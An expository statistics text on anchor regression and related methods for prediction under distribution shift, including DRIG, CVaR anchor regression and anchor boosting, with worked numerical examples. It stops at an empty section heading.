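The theorem needs two assumptions that *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* identifies as crucial. The system must be linear, and the anchor must be exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it. Because the system is linear, a shift can change the average residual without changing its spread. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a version for non-linear predictors by replacing $X^\top b$ with any function $g(X)$, but they could not describe the shifts it protects against as simply as in the linear case. Londschien has the same reservation about versions that use decision trees and neural networks.

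The remaining technical conditions are that the noise has mean zero, all variables have finite variance, $I-B$ is invertible, and the future shift is independent of the noise. The last condition rules out, for example, a hospital that adjusts its machine patient by patient in response to unrecorded symptoms.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also assumed that the noise is independent of the anchor. This is demanding in practice, since it implies that patients vary equally around the average in every hospital. Londschien showed in 2026 that it is enough for the noise and the anchor to be uncorrelated, so one hospital's readings may vary twice as much as another's. The proof above already covers this weaker assumption, because it uses only the fact that the best linear prediction of the noise from the anchor is zero.

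Under this relaxation, the shifted distribution has the noise of the training mixture, averaged over all hospitals. If one hospital is much noisier than the rest, its own risk can therefore exceed the computed worst case even when its shift lies inside the set. Londschien regards this as a strength, because giving noisy hospitals extra weight would increase the predictor's variance without making it more robust to shifts.

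### What finite samples add

All of this describes the population, as if the training data were unlimited. With a finite sample, the average residual in each environment is only an estimate, and a small environment gives a poor one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound the resulting loss for discrete anchors. They give every environment equal weight, so that a few large ones cannot dominate the penalty, and add a lasso penalty to allow for many predictors. Let $d$ be the number of predictors, $s$ the number with non-zero coefficients in the population solution, $m$ the number of environments and $n_{\min}$ the number of cases in the smallest one. With Gaussian noise and predictors that are not too close to collinear, the worst-case risk of the fitted predictor exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case risk by at most something of the order

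$$\frac{s\,(\log d + \log m)}{n_{\min}},$$

with a probability that approaches one as the data grow.

An ordinary lasso has a comparable bound of order $s\log d/n$, where $n$ is the total number of cases. The anchor regression bound depends strongly on the size of the smallest environment, but only logarithmically on the number of environments. For example, ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each have the same total as nine with 1,100 and one with 100, but the bound is ten times larger for the second group. The theorem gives only a rate, with unspecified constants, so nobody can use it to calculate a margin of error for a particular model. *Causal Regularization* (2022) derives a bound on out-of-sample risk for any coefficient vector, not only the fitted one, initially for Gaussian data.

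Small environments also weaken the penalty itself. Londschien points out that the square of an estimated average is too large on average: its expected value is $\mu_e(b)^2 + \sigma_e^2(b)/n_e$, where $n_e$ is the number of cases in the environment. Part of the penalty therefore falls on ordinary scatter, and the fit behaves as if $\gamma$ were smaller. When all environments have $n_e$ cases, the effective strength works out at

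$$\frac{\gamma}{1 + (\gamma-1)/n_e},$$

which can never exceed $n_e$. With ten patients per hospital, a nominal $\gamma$ of 5 acts like 3.6 and a nominal $\gamma$ of 100 like 9.2. Subtracting an estimate of the extra term would remove the bias, but the criterion would then no longer be convex, and a solver could stop at a solution that is not the best one.

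## What does the causal assumption gain, and what does it cost when it is wrong?

The small model from the previous section allows a direct comparison between a distance ball and an anchor regression set. In that model, a one-unit increase in $X$ raises $Y$ by one unit, and a one-unit increase in the hidden confounder $H$ raises $X$ by one unit and directly adds two units to $Y$. The four predictors $bX$ have coefficients 2 (anchor partialled out), 1.67 (least squares), 1.29 (anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$) and 1 (the causal coefficient). Suppose the analyst wants protection against an outside influence that adds at most $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ units to $X$, the limit that $\gamma = 5$ covers.

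### A ball wide enough for the same shift

Without any shift, $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances 2 and 11, and covariance 4. Adding $t$ to $X$ raises both averages by $t$ and changes nothing else. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions that differ only in their means is half the squared difference, weighted by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

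$$D = \tfrac12\,(t,t)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(t,t)^\top = \frac{5t^2}{12}.$$

At $t^2 = 5$ this is $25/12$, or about 2.08, so a ball around the unshifted distribution needs at least that radius to contain the shifted distribution.

The next step is to find the worst-case risk of $bX$ over the ball. The residual $Y - bX$ is normal with mean zero, and its variance $\sigma_b^2$ is the predictor's error without a shift. For a given divergence, the change that raises the squared error most is to widen the distribution of the residual, keep it normal, and leave the distribution of $X$ given the residual as it was. Multiplying the variance by $r$ in this way moves the distribution by

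$$\tfrac12\,(r - 1 - \ln r).$$

Setting this equal to $25/12$ gives $r \approx 7.13$. Since $b$ does not appear in the formula, the factor is the same for every linear predictor.

| Predictor | Coefficient $b$ | Error without a shift | Worst case in the ball | Worst case for $X$ shifts up to $\sqrt5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor partialled out | 2 | 3.00 | 21.4 | 8.00 |
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 23.0 | 5.44 |
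| $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 28.7 | 4.43 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.00 | 35.7 | 5.00 |

The minimax predictor for the ball is therefore $2X$, with a bound of 21.4, while anchor regression guarantees an error of at most 4.43 on its own set. If the shift in $X$ happens at full size, $2X$ has an error of 8.00 and the anchor regression predictor has an error of 4.43, so the causal assumption improves the predictor as well as the bound. A ball small enough to give $2X$ a bound of 4.43 has a radius of about 0.043 and covers shifts in $X$ only up to 0.32, a seventh of the largest shift in the structured set.

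Fauß, Dytso and Poor (2020), in *MMSE Bounds Under Kullback–Leibler Divergence Constraints on the Joint Input-Output Distribution*, proved that when the centre of the ball is a normal distribution, no predictor, linear or non-linear, has a smaller worst-case squared error than the ordinary regression for that distribution, whatever the radius. A larger radius raises the error bound roughly in proportion but does not change the recommended predictor.

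An analyst would more likely centre the ball on the training distribution, because the unshifted distribution is not directly observed, but this makes little difference. If the anchor is normally distributed with the same variance as before, the shift in $X$ lies at a divergence of 1.21 from the training distribution and the factor is 5.04. The best predictor for the ball is then least squares, with a bound of 18.5.

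### Why protection along $X$ does not pay inside a ball

The worst distribution that Fauß and colleagues derive explains the result. It has the same averages, spread of $X$ and regression line as the centre, but more scatter of $Y$ around that line. In the example, the variance of $Y$ around $2X$ rises from 3 to 21.4. No function of $X$ can predict this extra scatter, so a predictor cannot guard against it.

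Lowering the coefficient from 2 to 1.29 makes the residual almost insensitive to shifts in $X$, but it also leaves more of $H$ in the residual and raises the residual variance from 3.00 to 4.02. The ball contains a distribution that multiplies this larger variance by 7.13. The lower coefficient helps only if the analyst can exclude that distribution, which requires a claim about which changes can happen.

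Shift sets defined without a causal model can also be narrower than a ball. Yang and colleagues describe group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which takes the worst case over predefined groups in the training data. With the two anchor values as groups, it selects least squares in the example and guarantees a bound of 3.67. This bound is lower than 4.43, but it covers shifts in $X$ only up to one unit, the size already present in training.

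A shift set can also cover the right variable but the wrong kind of change. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider errors in the recording of $X$ that leave $Y$ alone. Guarding against such errors with variance up to $\gamma$ is equivalent to ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\gamma b^2$ to the squared error. For a variance of 5, starting from the unshifted distribution, the best coefficient in the example is 0.57. If $X$ itself changes and $Y$ responds, this predictor has an error of 8.00 at $t = \sqrt5$, the same as the unprotected $2X$. The two sets allow disturbances of the same size in $X$ and differ only in whether $Y$ responds.

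### A shift in the hidden variable

Suppose the analyst has fitted the model with $\gamma = 5$, expecting shifts in $X$, but $H$ shifts instead. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, $Y$ is the number of bicycle rentals, $X$ is the temperature and $H$ is the humidity, which nobody recorded. The training periods may have differed in temperature for reasons unrelated to humidity, while the next season is more humid.

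If $H$ rises by $s$, then $X$ rises by $s$ and $Y$ rises by $3s$ ($s$ through $X$ and $2s$ directly). The residual changes by $(3-b)s$, which adds $(3-b)^2s^2$ to the loss. Shifting $X$ alone by $t$ adds $(1-b)^2t^2$. Shifting $Y$ alone by $u$ adds $u^2$ whatever the coefficient $b$, because $Y$ does not influence $X$ in this model.

| Predictor | No shift | $X$ shifts by 2 | $H$ shifts by 2 | $Y$ shifts by 2 |
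|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor partialled out ($b = 2$) | 3.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Least squares ($b = 1.67$) | 3.22 | 5.00 | 10.33 | 7.22 |
| $\gamma = 5$ ($b = 1.29$) | 4.02 | 4.35 | 15.78 | 8.02 |
| Causal coefficient ($b = 1$) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 21.00 | 9.00 |

When $H$ shifts, each step towards the causal coefficient makes the prediction worse. The predictor with $\gamma = 5$ has more than twice the error of the one that gives no weight to differences between anchor values. Its guaranteed bound of 4.43 does not cover shifts in $H$, because they lie outside the set. Its error exceeds the bound once $H$ moves by 0.37, just over a third of the standard deviation of $H$, and is 3.6 times the bound at $s = 2$.

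The ball does cover this case. A shift of $H$ by $s$ lies at a divergence of $5s^2/12$, so the ball of radius $25/12$ contains shifts in $H$ up to the same size as shifts in $X$. It also contains shifts in $Y$ up to 3.5 units. The bound of 21.4 for $2X$ holds for all three kinds of shift, though it is very loose. It is 21.4 rather than 4.43 because the ball does not require us to say which variable will move.

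The predictors alone cannot show whether $X$ or $H$ shifted, because a shift of 2 in either one leaves $X$ normal with mean 2 and variance 2. A hospital or bicycle company monitoring its incoming data would see the same change in both cases and could tell them apart only once outcomes arrived. Tests on training data also have limits, which a later section discusses.

### Protection in one direction, exposure in another

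If all three variables shift at once, the residual moves by

$$(1-b)\,t + (3-b)\,s + u.$$

For any coefficient between 1 and 3, the sizes of the first two weights add up to 2, the direct effect of $H$ on $Y$, so reducing the sensitivity to $X$ increases the sensitivity to $H$ by the same amount. Outside that range, moving the coefficient toward it reduces both. If $H$ affected $Y$ only through $X$, the two weights would be equal, and the causal coefficient would protect against both shifts.

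The same happens in the general linear model. The penalty limits the residual's sensitivity only to the directions in which the anchor moved the data. Sensitivity to other directions enters the criterion through the noise, since noise in $H$ and a shift in $H$ affect the residual with the same weight. Greater sensitivity to those directions therefore shows up only as a higher error without a shift, here 4.02 instead of 3.00, which looks the same as the error that protection normally adds. The computed worst-case risk does not show how exposed the predictor has become to shifts in other directions. This exposure need not rise in every model, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

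The bound may be uninformative about shifts unlike those in training. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the anchor moves $X$ and $H$ together by the same amount in training. These shifts cancel in the error of the predictor $2X$, so anchor regression selects $b = 2$ and gives a worst-case risk of 3.00 for every shift strength. But a shift of $\sqrt5$ in either $X$ or $H$ alone raises the risk to 8.00.

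Each additional predictor adds a coefficient, which typically allows the fit to cancel one more direction of shift. But no choice of coefficients can cancel a change in the outcome that leaves every predictor unchanged.

### What changes if the anchor moves the hidden variable

Defenders of anchor regression can reply that the analyst used the wrong anchor. If the training data had come from periods that differed in humidity, the set would have included shifts in $H$.

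As the previous section showed, the penalty raises the coefficient with such an anchor instead of lowering it. At $\gamma = 5$ the coefficient is 2.71, and the error at $s = 2$ is 4.35 instead of 15.78. The reply is sound, but the new predictor has the opposite weakness, with an error of 15.78 under a shift of 2 in $X$ alone.

Both directions enter the set if there are two independent anchors, each with values $+1$ and $-1$, one acting on $X$ and the other on $H$. The criterion becomes

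$$(1+\gamma)\big[(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + 1,$$

and its minimiser is $b = 2$ for every $\gamma$. The guarantee at $\gamma = 5$ covers all combinations with $t^2 + s^2 \le 5$, and the bound is 13.0. On the same set, the coefficient 1.29 has a worst-case risk of 19.1 and the causal coefficient 25.0. The honest answer in this example is thus the same predictor that the ball recommended, with a tighter bound. Most of the apparent gain from 21.4 to 4.43 depended on the claim that $H$ would stay put.

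Rothenhäusler and colleagues find it desirable to include as many anchors as possible, but warn that anchors for shifts that will not occur can make the predictor too conservative. Even when the anchors capture the right directions, protecting against stronger shifts can increase the error on common cases. In Londschien's example of rare shifts, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, which covers these shifts, lowers the error on the rare environments from 3.17 to 2.74 but raises it from 3.22 to 3.68 on the common ones, which account for nine in ten cases.

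When an anchor moves only the outcome, the coefficient that gives stable predictions can be one with no causal meaning. Rothenhäusler and colleagues imagine predicting a city's economic output from its pollution, with training periods that differ in output. They consider it ill-advised to guard against shifts in pollution in this case, because the variation starts in output and pollution follows it. A minimal version is $Y = u + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X = Y + \varepsilon_X$, where $u$ is the shift in output and each noise term has variance one. Pollution has no effect on output, so the causal coefficient is 0, and its error is $1 + u^2$. The coefficient 1 has an error of 1 whatever the size of $u$.

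### Causal coefficients as predictors

These cases limit the use of causal coefficients for prediction. The coefficients minimise the worst-case risk only when, as Bühlmann states, a change of environment neither acts directly on the outcome nor alters the mechanism between predictors and outcome.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested how the causal assumption holds up under real changes, using 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set contains several domains, which are environments in the sense used here. They used existing research to sort each task's features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. The arguably causal features included these as well as features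 with plausible effects in both directions. For a diabetes diagnosis, education and former smoking were causal, obesity was arguably causal, and high blood pressure was anti-causal, meaning that the disease contributes to it.

Nastl and Hardt then tuned a range of standard and specialised learning methods on each group of features and compared the best models. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only causal ones, both in the training domains and in new domains. The causal models' accuracy dropped at least as much between domains. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Moving single features from one group to another did not change the conclusions.

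Part of the explanation is that the restriction discards so much information. For hospital mortality, it kept only five of 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt do not think their results refute the theory, which assumes that the data include all direct causes of the outcome and that new domains arise from interventions on the features. They argue that ordinary tabular data are unlikely to meet these assumptions, and that proponents should produce real benchmarks on which causal methods succeed.

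Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. They measured concept shift, a change in the relation between a feature and the outcome. Many features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the largest shifts, while many non-causal features had almost none. A true causal mechanism should have stayed the same, so either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables were confounding the relation. Machlanski and colleagues take this as evidence that the assumptions failed, rather than as a test of whether causal predictors generalise better. The two papers agree on this point more than their titles suggest. The practical problem of choosing a model remains, because careful experts chose those features and could not tell in advance that the relations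 would change.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome depends on a causal feature $x$ and on non-causal features $r$:

$$y = ax + s\,\beta^\top r + \text{noise}.$$

The factor $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all features did better when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, and the causal model did better when $s$ changed to $-1$. If $r$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$, the causal model's error exceeds the noise variance by a constant times $s^2$, and the error of the model with all features exceeds it by the same constant times $(1-s)^2$. The causal model is therefore better only when $s$ is below one half, which means the non-causal relation has lost more than half its strength. In the three real tasks, most of the non-causal relations had barely weakened.

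## Which other shifts along known directions can be guarded against?

Anchor regression covers shifts along the directions in which the anchor moved the training averages, up to a multiple of their typical size. Real data often don't fit this description well. For example, hospitals may record the anchor with error, their patients may differ in spread rather than average, and the most damaging shift may have affected only one hospital in twenty. Several methods change the shift set to suit such cases. With the linear ones, the analyst can still compute the worst-case risk from training data without knowing the causal coefficients, which is what made the original theorem useful.

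### An anchor recorded with error

In a medical example from *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, smoking affects both a patient's current health, which is the predictor, and the patient's later health, which is the outcome. Smoking varies between regions and over time, so it would make a natural anchor, but the training data may not record it. They may contain a proxy instead, for example a survey answer. The paper models the proxy as

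$$W = \beta A + \varepsilon_W,$$

where the error $\varepsilon_W$ is independent of everything else.

The simplest remedy is to run anchor regression with $W$ in place of $A$. The criterion still equals a worst-case risk, but over a smaller set. For a single anchor with variance one, which a shift replaces with a new value $\nu$, the set is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nu^2] \le 1 + (\gamma - 1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_W^2]}.$$

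The number $\rho$ is the reliability of the proxy, the share of its variance that comes from the anchor. With a perfect proxy, $\rho = 1$ and the limit is $\gamma$ as before. A noisy proxy explains only a share $\rho$ of the anchor's contribution to the squared residual, so the penalty is only $\rho$ times what it would be with a perfect proxy.

In the small model used so far, $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, where $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$. If the proxy has a reliability of 0.5, a nominal strength of 5 acts like 3. The coefficient is 1.40 instead of 1.29, and the computed worst case of 4.20 holds only for shifts up to 1.73. For shifts up to 2.24, the range implied by the nominal strength, the true worst case is slightly higher, at 4.52. At a reliability of 0.1, the computed worst case is 3.82 and the true one over that same range is 5.07, which is a serious gap.

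Raising the strength to $1 + (\gamma-1)/\rho$ would correct this, but data on $X$, $Y$ and $W$ do not determine $\rho$. Suppose that $A$ and all the noise terms are normal and that the reliability is 0.5. The same data could then come from a model in which $W$ is the anchor itself, measured exactly, each unit of $W$ moves $X by half a unit, and $X$ has additional noise of variance one half. Protection against five times the typical squared shift requires the coefficient 1.29 if the proxy is noisy and 1.40 if it is exact. With several anchors, no single strength corrects the set even when the reliabilities are known, because noise shrinks the set more in some directions than in others. A strength large enough for the worst-measured direction makes the set too large in the rest.

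If the proxy $W$ captures every direction in which the anchor $A$ varies, measurement error affects only guarantees against bounded shifts. A residual is then uncorrelated with $W$ exactly when it is uncorrelated with $A$, so the error does no harm in the limit $\gamma \to \infty$.

A second proxy $Z$, with an error independent of the first, solves the problem. Write $R = Y - X^\top b$ for the residual. The modified criterion for a single anchor is

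$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] + (\gamma - 1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]\,\mathbb{E}[RZ]}{\mathbb{E}[WZ]}.$$

If the anchor contributes $cA$ to the residual, the numerator is $c^2\beta_W\beta_Z$ and the denominator is $\beta_W\beta_Z$, where $\beta_W$ and $\beta_Z$ are the effects of the anchor on the two proxies. The fraction is therefore $c^2$, the penalty that a perfectly recorded anchor would give. The one-proxy penalty divides by $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$, which includes the variance of the error in $W$, whereas errors that are independent of each other drop out of $\mathbb{E}[WZ]$. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* proves the equality for anchors of any dimension, provided that both proxies have the same dimension as the anchor and capture all of its directions. This condition fails if, for example, $W$ measures only smoking and $Z$ only income, because neither can then correct for the error in the other.

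Independent errors are a strong requirement. Two questionnaires would probably violate it, because a patient who understates smoking on one is likely to do so on the other. The shared error inflates $\mathbb{E}[WZ]$ and shrinks the set again. A questionnaire and a blood test would be a better pair.

Unequal noise in the proxies can also make the fit rely on the wrong predictors. In one of the paper's simulations, one anchor shifted the causes of the outcome, another shifted its effects, and the proxies measured the second anchor much less accurately. The one-proxy method put more weight on the effects because they looked less sensitive to shifts than they were, while the two-proxy method put more weight on the causes.

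### Sets centred on an expected shift

The original set is centred on the training average and is widest where the anchor varied most. An analyst may know more than that. Forecasts may say that next summer will be two degrees warmer, or a hospital may expect changes in only one of its anchors. The same paper lets the user choose a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the future anchor. Let $c^\top A$ be the best linear prediction of the residual from the anchor, $\Sigma_A$ the anchor's training covariance and $b_0$ an intercept. The targeted criterion is

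$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - X^\top b)^2] + c^\top(\Sigma - \Sigma_A)\,c + (c^\top\mu - b_0)^2.$$

It equals the expected loss if the anchor has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Its minimiser also has the smallest worst-case risk over all shifts $\mu + \delta$ with $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] \preceq \Sigma$, which form an ellipsoid around $\mu$. Anchor regression is the case $\mu = 0$, $\Sigma = \gamma\Sigma_A$ and $b_0 = 0$.

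If the analyst of the small model knows that the anchor will add exactly 2 to $X$, the best predictor is $2X - 2$, with an error of 3.00. The predictor with $\gamma = 5$ has an error of 4.35 at that shift. But if the anchor adds nothing, the targeted predictor has an error of 7.00, compared with 4.02 for the predictor with $\gamma = 5$. Targeting therefore helps when a forecast of the anchor is better than the rough assumption that the future resembles the past on a larger scale. It also requires an anchor whose future value makes sense as a number, such as temperature but not a list of hospitals.

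### Differences in spread

The penalty in anchor regression depends only on average residuals. If two hospitals have the same average blood reading but the readings vary far more at one of them, the penalty is zero for every coefficient, even though one can tell from the data which reading is unstable.

*Causality-oriented robustness* makes use of such differences with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients, or DRIG. Let $R_e(b)$ be the expected squared error in environment $e$, let 0 be the environment with the smallest error, and let the weights $\omega_e$ add up to one. DRIG minimises

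$$R_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\,\big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

This is least squares on the reference environment alone at $\gamma = 0$ and on the pooled data at $\gamma = 1$.

The proof of the guarantee is shorter than the one for anchor regression. Collect everything that enters $X$ and $Y$ from outside the equations in environment $e$ (noise, hidden influences and shifts) in one vector $\varepsilon_e$, and let $S_e = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_e\varepsilon_e^\top]$. The residual is $w^\top\varepsilon_e$, so $R_e(b) = w^\top S_e w$, and the criterion is

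$$w^\top\Big[S_0 + \gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e - S_0)\Big]w.$$

This is the largest risk over all outside influences $v$ whose matrix $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ does not exceed the bracket. The set stretches in every direction in which the environments differ from the reference in average or spread.

The small model shows the difference between the methods. Replace the anchor with two equally large hospitals. In the first, nothing disturbs $X$. In the second, a disturbance with mean zero and variance 2 affects it. Average residuals are zero in both hospitals, so anchor regression returns the least-squares coefficient 1.67 at every strength. The DRIG criterion is

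$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma(1-b)^2,$$

which is the criterion of the original worked example. At $\gamma = 5$ it gives the coefficient 1.29 and guarantees an error of at most 4.43 for disturbances of mean square up to 5. The least-squares coefficient has an error of 5.44 there.

If the environments differ only in their averages and the reference environment has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression have the same criterion. Otherwise, for $\gamma \ge 1$, the DRIG set contains the anchor regression set and is often much larger. With two environments, anchor regression can extend protection only within a two-dimensional space, however many variables the shift affected. DRIG can cover all directions if all variables were disturbed.

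The added assumption is that the reference environment has the smallest outside influences in every direction, so that $S_0 \preceq S_e$ for all $e$. Because the causal coefficients are the same in every environment, the analyst can check this before fitting by comparing the second-moment matrices of the observed $X$ and $Y$. When no single environment is smallest, a weaker condition can be enough, namely that one group of environments has sufficiently stronger disturbances than the others.

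DRIG treats all excess variance as a sign of future shifts. This is right if the disturbance could grow, but too cautious if one hospital merely has a noisier ward that will never be typical. Londschien instead keeps the training average of the noise in the guarantee. An analyst can see from the data that the spread differs, but needs knowledge of the hospitals to judge whether the difference will widen.

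The method gets its name from the limit $\gamma \to \infty$, where the gradient of the error in the reference environment must equal the weighted average of the gradients in all environments. That is one equation per predictor, so two environments can be enough to determine all the coefficients. These coefficients are causal if the disturbances affect all the predictors but neither the outcome nor hidden variables. Anchor regression gets only one equation from each environment after the first. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two predictors whose causal coefficients are 1 and 0. With the environment as anchor, there is one equation for two coefficients, and the anchor regression path misses the causal solution however large $\gamma$ becomes. The paper's own regulariser gets closer to it.

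A DRIG set can also be shaped to fit the place where the model will be used. If unlabelled cases from a new hospital are available, a variant called DRIG-A chooses a separate strength for each environment so that the resulting matrix matches the new hospital's data as closely as possible. DRIG-A+ replaces the single strength with a matrix, which allows shapes that no weighting of the training environments could produce, but it generally no longer recovers the causal coefficients at the extreme. It is meant for prediction in one known place, and an ordinary regression does as well given enough labelled cases from that place.

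### Large shifts that are rare

Averaging over environments hides rare large shifts. In an example from Londschien, 90% of the data come from environments that shift one predictor by one unit, and the other 10% come from environments that shift another predictor by three. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both predictors, so anchor regression gives them equal coefficients. At $\gamma = 10$, the smallest strength that covers the rare shifts, the shift set is a disc of radius 3.

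CVaR anchor regression replaces the average in the penalty with a tail average. The conditional value at risk, CVaR, of a quantity at level $\alpha$ is its mean over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. The criterion is

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big),$$

where $\mu_e(b)$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ are again the mean and variance of the residual in environment $e$, and $w_e$ is the environment's share of the data. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary anchor regression. At $\alpha = 0.1$ only the tenth of the data with the largest average errors counts in the penalty.

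The guarantee follows from the original theorem because the tail average equals the largest average that reweighting the data can produce when no weight may rise by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Each reweighting has its own average squared shift and hence its own ellipsoid, and the criterion equals the worst-case risk over the union of these ellipsoids. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, this union is the smallest convex set containing the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, it contains every training shift.

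In the example, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ give a diamond that reaches 1 along the first predictor and 3 along the second. Its area is about a fifth of the disc's. The table shows the effect on the predictor.

| Method | Coefficients | Error, common environments | Error, rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 1$ (least squares) | 0.34 and 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.09 and 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
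| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.41 and 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The new predictor has a lower error than anchor regression at $\gamma = 10$ in both the rare and the common environments. It lowers the coefficient of the covariate with the large rare shifts and leaves the other coefficient high enough to be useful. Anchor regression has an error of at least 2.69 in the rare environments for every value of $\gamma$. In the common environments, the new predictor has a higher error than least squares, 3.45 instead of 3.22.

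The gain from CVaR anchor regression depends on the distribution of the shifts. If the distribution is elliptical, as a normal distribution is, the tail average is a fixed multiple $c_\alpha$ of the ordinary average. CVaR anchor regression with strength $\gamma$ then has the same population solution as anchor regression with strength $\gamma c_\alpha$, so there is no gain. For normal shifts along one direction, $c_{0.1}$ is about 4.4.

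The only remaining drawback in that case is higher variance, because fewer observations determine the penalty. In Londschien's formula for a model with one normal anchor, the large-sample variance of the coefficient, multiplied by the sample size, rises from 0.56 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.1$, with $\gamma = 1$ in both cases. Most of this increase comes from the stronger effective penalty. Ordinary anchor regression with $\gamma = 4.4$ already has a scaled variance of 0.86, so the tail itself adds about 1 per cent at this level. In simulations of three non-elliptical or misspecified models, a smaller $\alpha$ lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the risk once there were 1,000 observations. With fewer observations, it could raise the risk in one of the three.

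Small environments are a more practical worry because their squared average residuals are biased upward. This bias weakens the penalty in ordinary anchor regression, and in the CVaR version it can also determine which environments enter the tail. A hospital with ten patients may then count as one of the worst merely because its average is uncertain. Without a correction for this bias, the criterion is convex, and a solver can minimise it jointly over the coefficients and one extra threshold.

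### Where the theorem stops for other outcomes and predictors

All the guarantees so far assume linear models and squared error. A shift then changes the average of the residuals in proportion to the size of the shift and does not change their spread, so a model's behaviour under a one-unit shift determines its behaviour under a five-unit shift. This need not hold for a yes-or-no outcome or a flexible predictor.

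*Distributional Anchor Regression* extends the penalty to outcomes such as ordered categories, or survival times of patients who were still alive when the study ended. It replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood $-\ell$, which is small when the model gave the observed outcomes a high probability, and it replaces the residual with the score residual $r$. This is the derivative of a case's log-likelihood with respect to an extra intercept, evaluated at zero. In logistic regression it is the outcome minus its predicted probability. In a Cox survival model it is 1 or 0, according to whether the event occurred, minus the accumulated risk that the model had predicted. With $\Pi_A$ as the projection onto the anchor, the criterion is

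$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i + \frac{\xi}{n}\,\|\Pi_A r\|^2.$$

For a linear model with normal errors of constant variance, it reduces to anchor regression with $\xi = (\gamma-1)/2$.

Outside that case, no theorem equates the criterion with a worst-case loss at any finite $\xi$. The only remaining result is for $\xi \to \infty$, where the average score residual is the same under every intervention on the anchor if the expected residual is a linear function of the anchor. The variance and the rest of the residual's distribution can still change, and the result does not bound the loss. Linearity holds automatically for a categorical anchor, but the anchor's possible values are then the hospitals in the training data, which do not include a new hospital. Even with a valid instrument, the limit does not give the causal coefficients.

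A separate problem with flexible predictors is that the anchor criterion does not measure their error outside the range of the training data. Let $Y = X + \varepsilon_Y$ with noise of variance one, and let $X$ be uniform between $-2$ and 0 in one hospital and between 0 and 2 in the other. Suppose that a decision tree has learned the relation perfectly on the range from $-2$ to 2. Its average residual is zero in both hospitals, so the anchor criterion is 1 for every $\gamma$. Now let $X$ be uniform between 4 and 6 in a third hospital. A tree predicts the same value for every $X$ beyond the largest in its training data, so it predicts 2 for everyone, and its error is 10.33. If the theorem applied to trees, it would guarantee an error of at most 1 at $\gamma = 25$, which covers this shift.

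Even so, the penalty is easy to attach to such predictors. Bühlmann proposed a version based on boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, developed it into a method called anchor boosting. In ordinary boosting, each tree fits the current residuals. In anchor boosting it fits

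$$(y - f) + (\gamma - 1)\,P_A(y - f),$$

which is the patient's residual plus $\gamma - 1$ times the average residual in that patient's hospital. With $\gamma = 5$, a patient with a residual of 1 in a hospital with an average of 2 gets the target 9.

After choosing how the tree splits the patients, the algorithm sets all the tree's predicted values at once by minimising the criterion exactly. The values must be set together because changing the prediction for one group of patients also changes the hospital averages that enter the penalty for the others. Bühlmann's version omitted this step, which Londschien and colleagues found crucial at large $\gamma$, especially for yes-or-no outcomes. For those outcomes they use a probit model, in which the probability is a normal distribution function of the score. This makes the criterion convex, which a logistic model does not.

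Londschien and colleagues state that the robustness guarantee is unavailable for anchor boosting, apart from a preliminary result for $\gamma = \infty$. The guarantee does extend to some models that transform the data non-linearly, if the linear causal model holds for the transformed variables. For trees, they rely on two informal arguments. The first is that equalising the average residuals across hospitals helps in the linear case and may help here. The second is that trees make constant predictions outside the training range, so the predictions stay within the values already observed. The second argument is reasonable when the outcome levels off, as many biological quantities do, but constant predictions give no protection in the example above, where the outcome keeps rising.

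Neural networks are trained on small batches of cases, which raises a further difficulty. A batch may contain only a few cases from each environment, so the average residuals are unreliable. Londschien suggests drawing a fixed number of cases from every environment for each batch and subtracting the expected bias. This correction is incomplete for the tail average, because choosing the worst environments from noisy estimates introduces further bias.

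### A radius measured through the causal model

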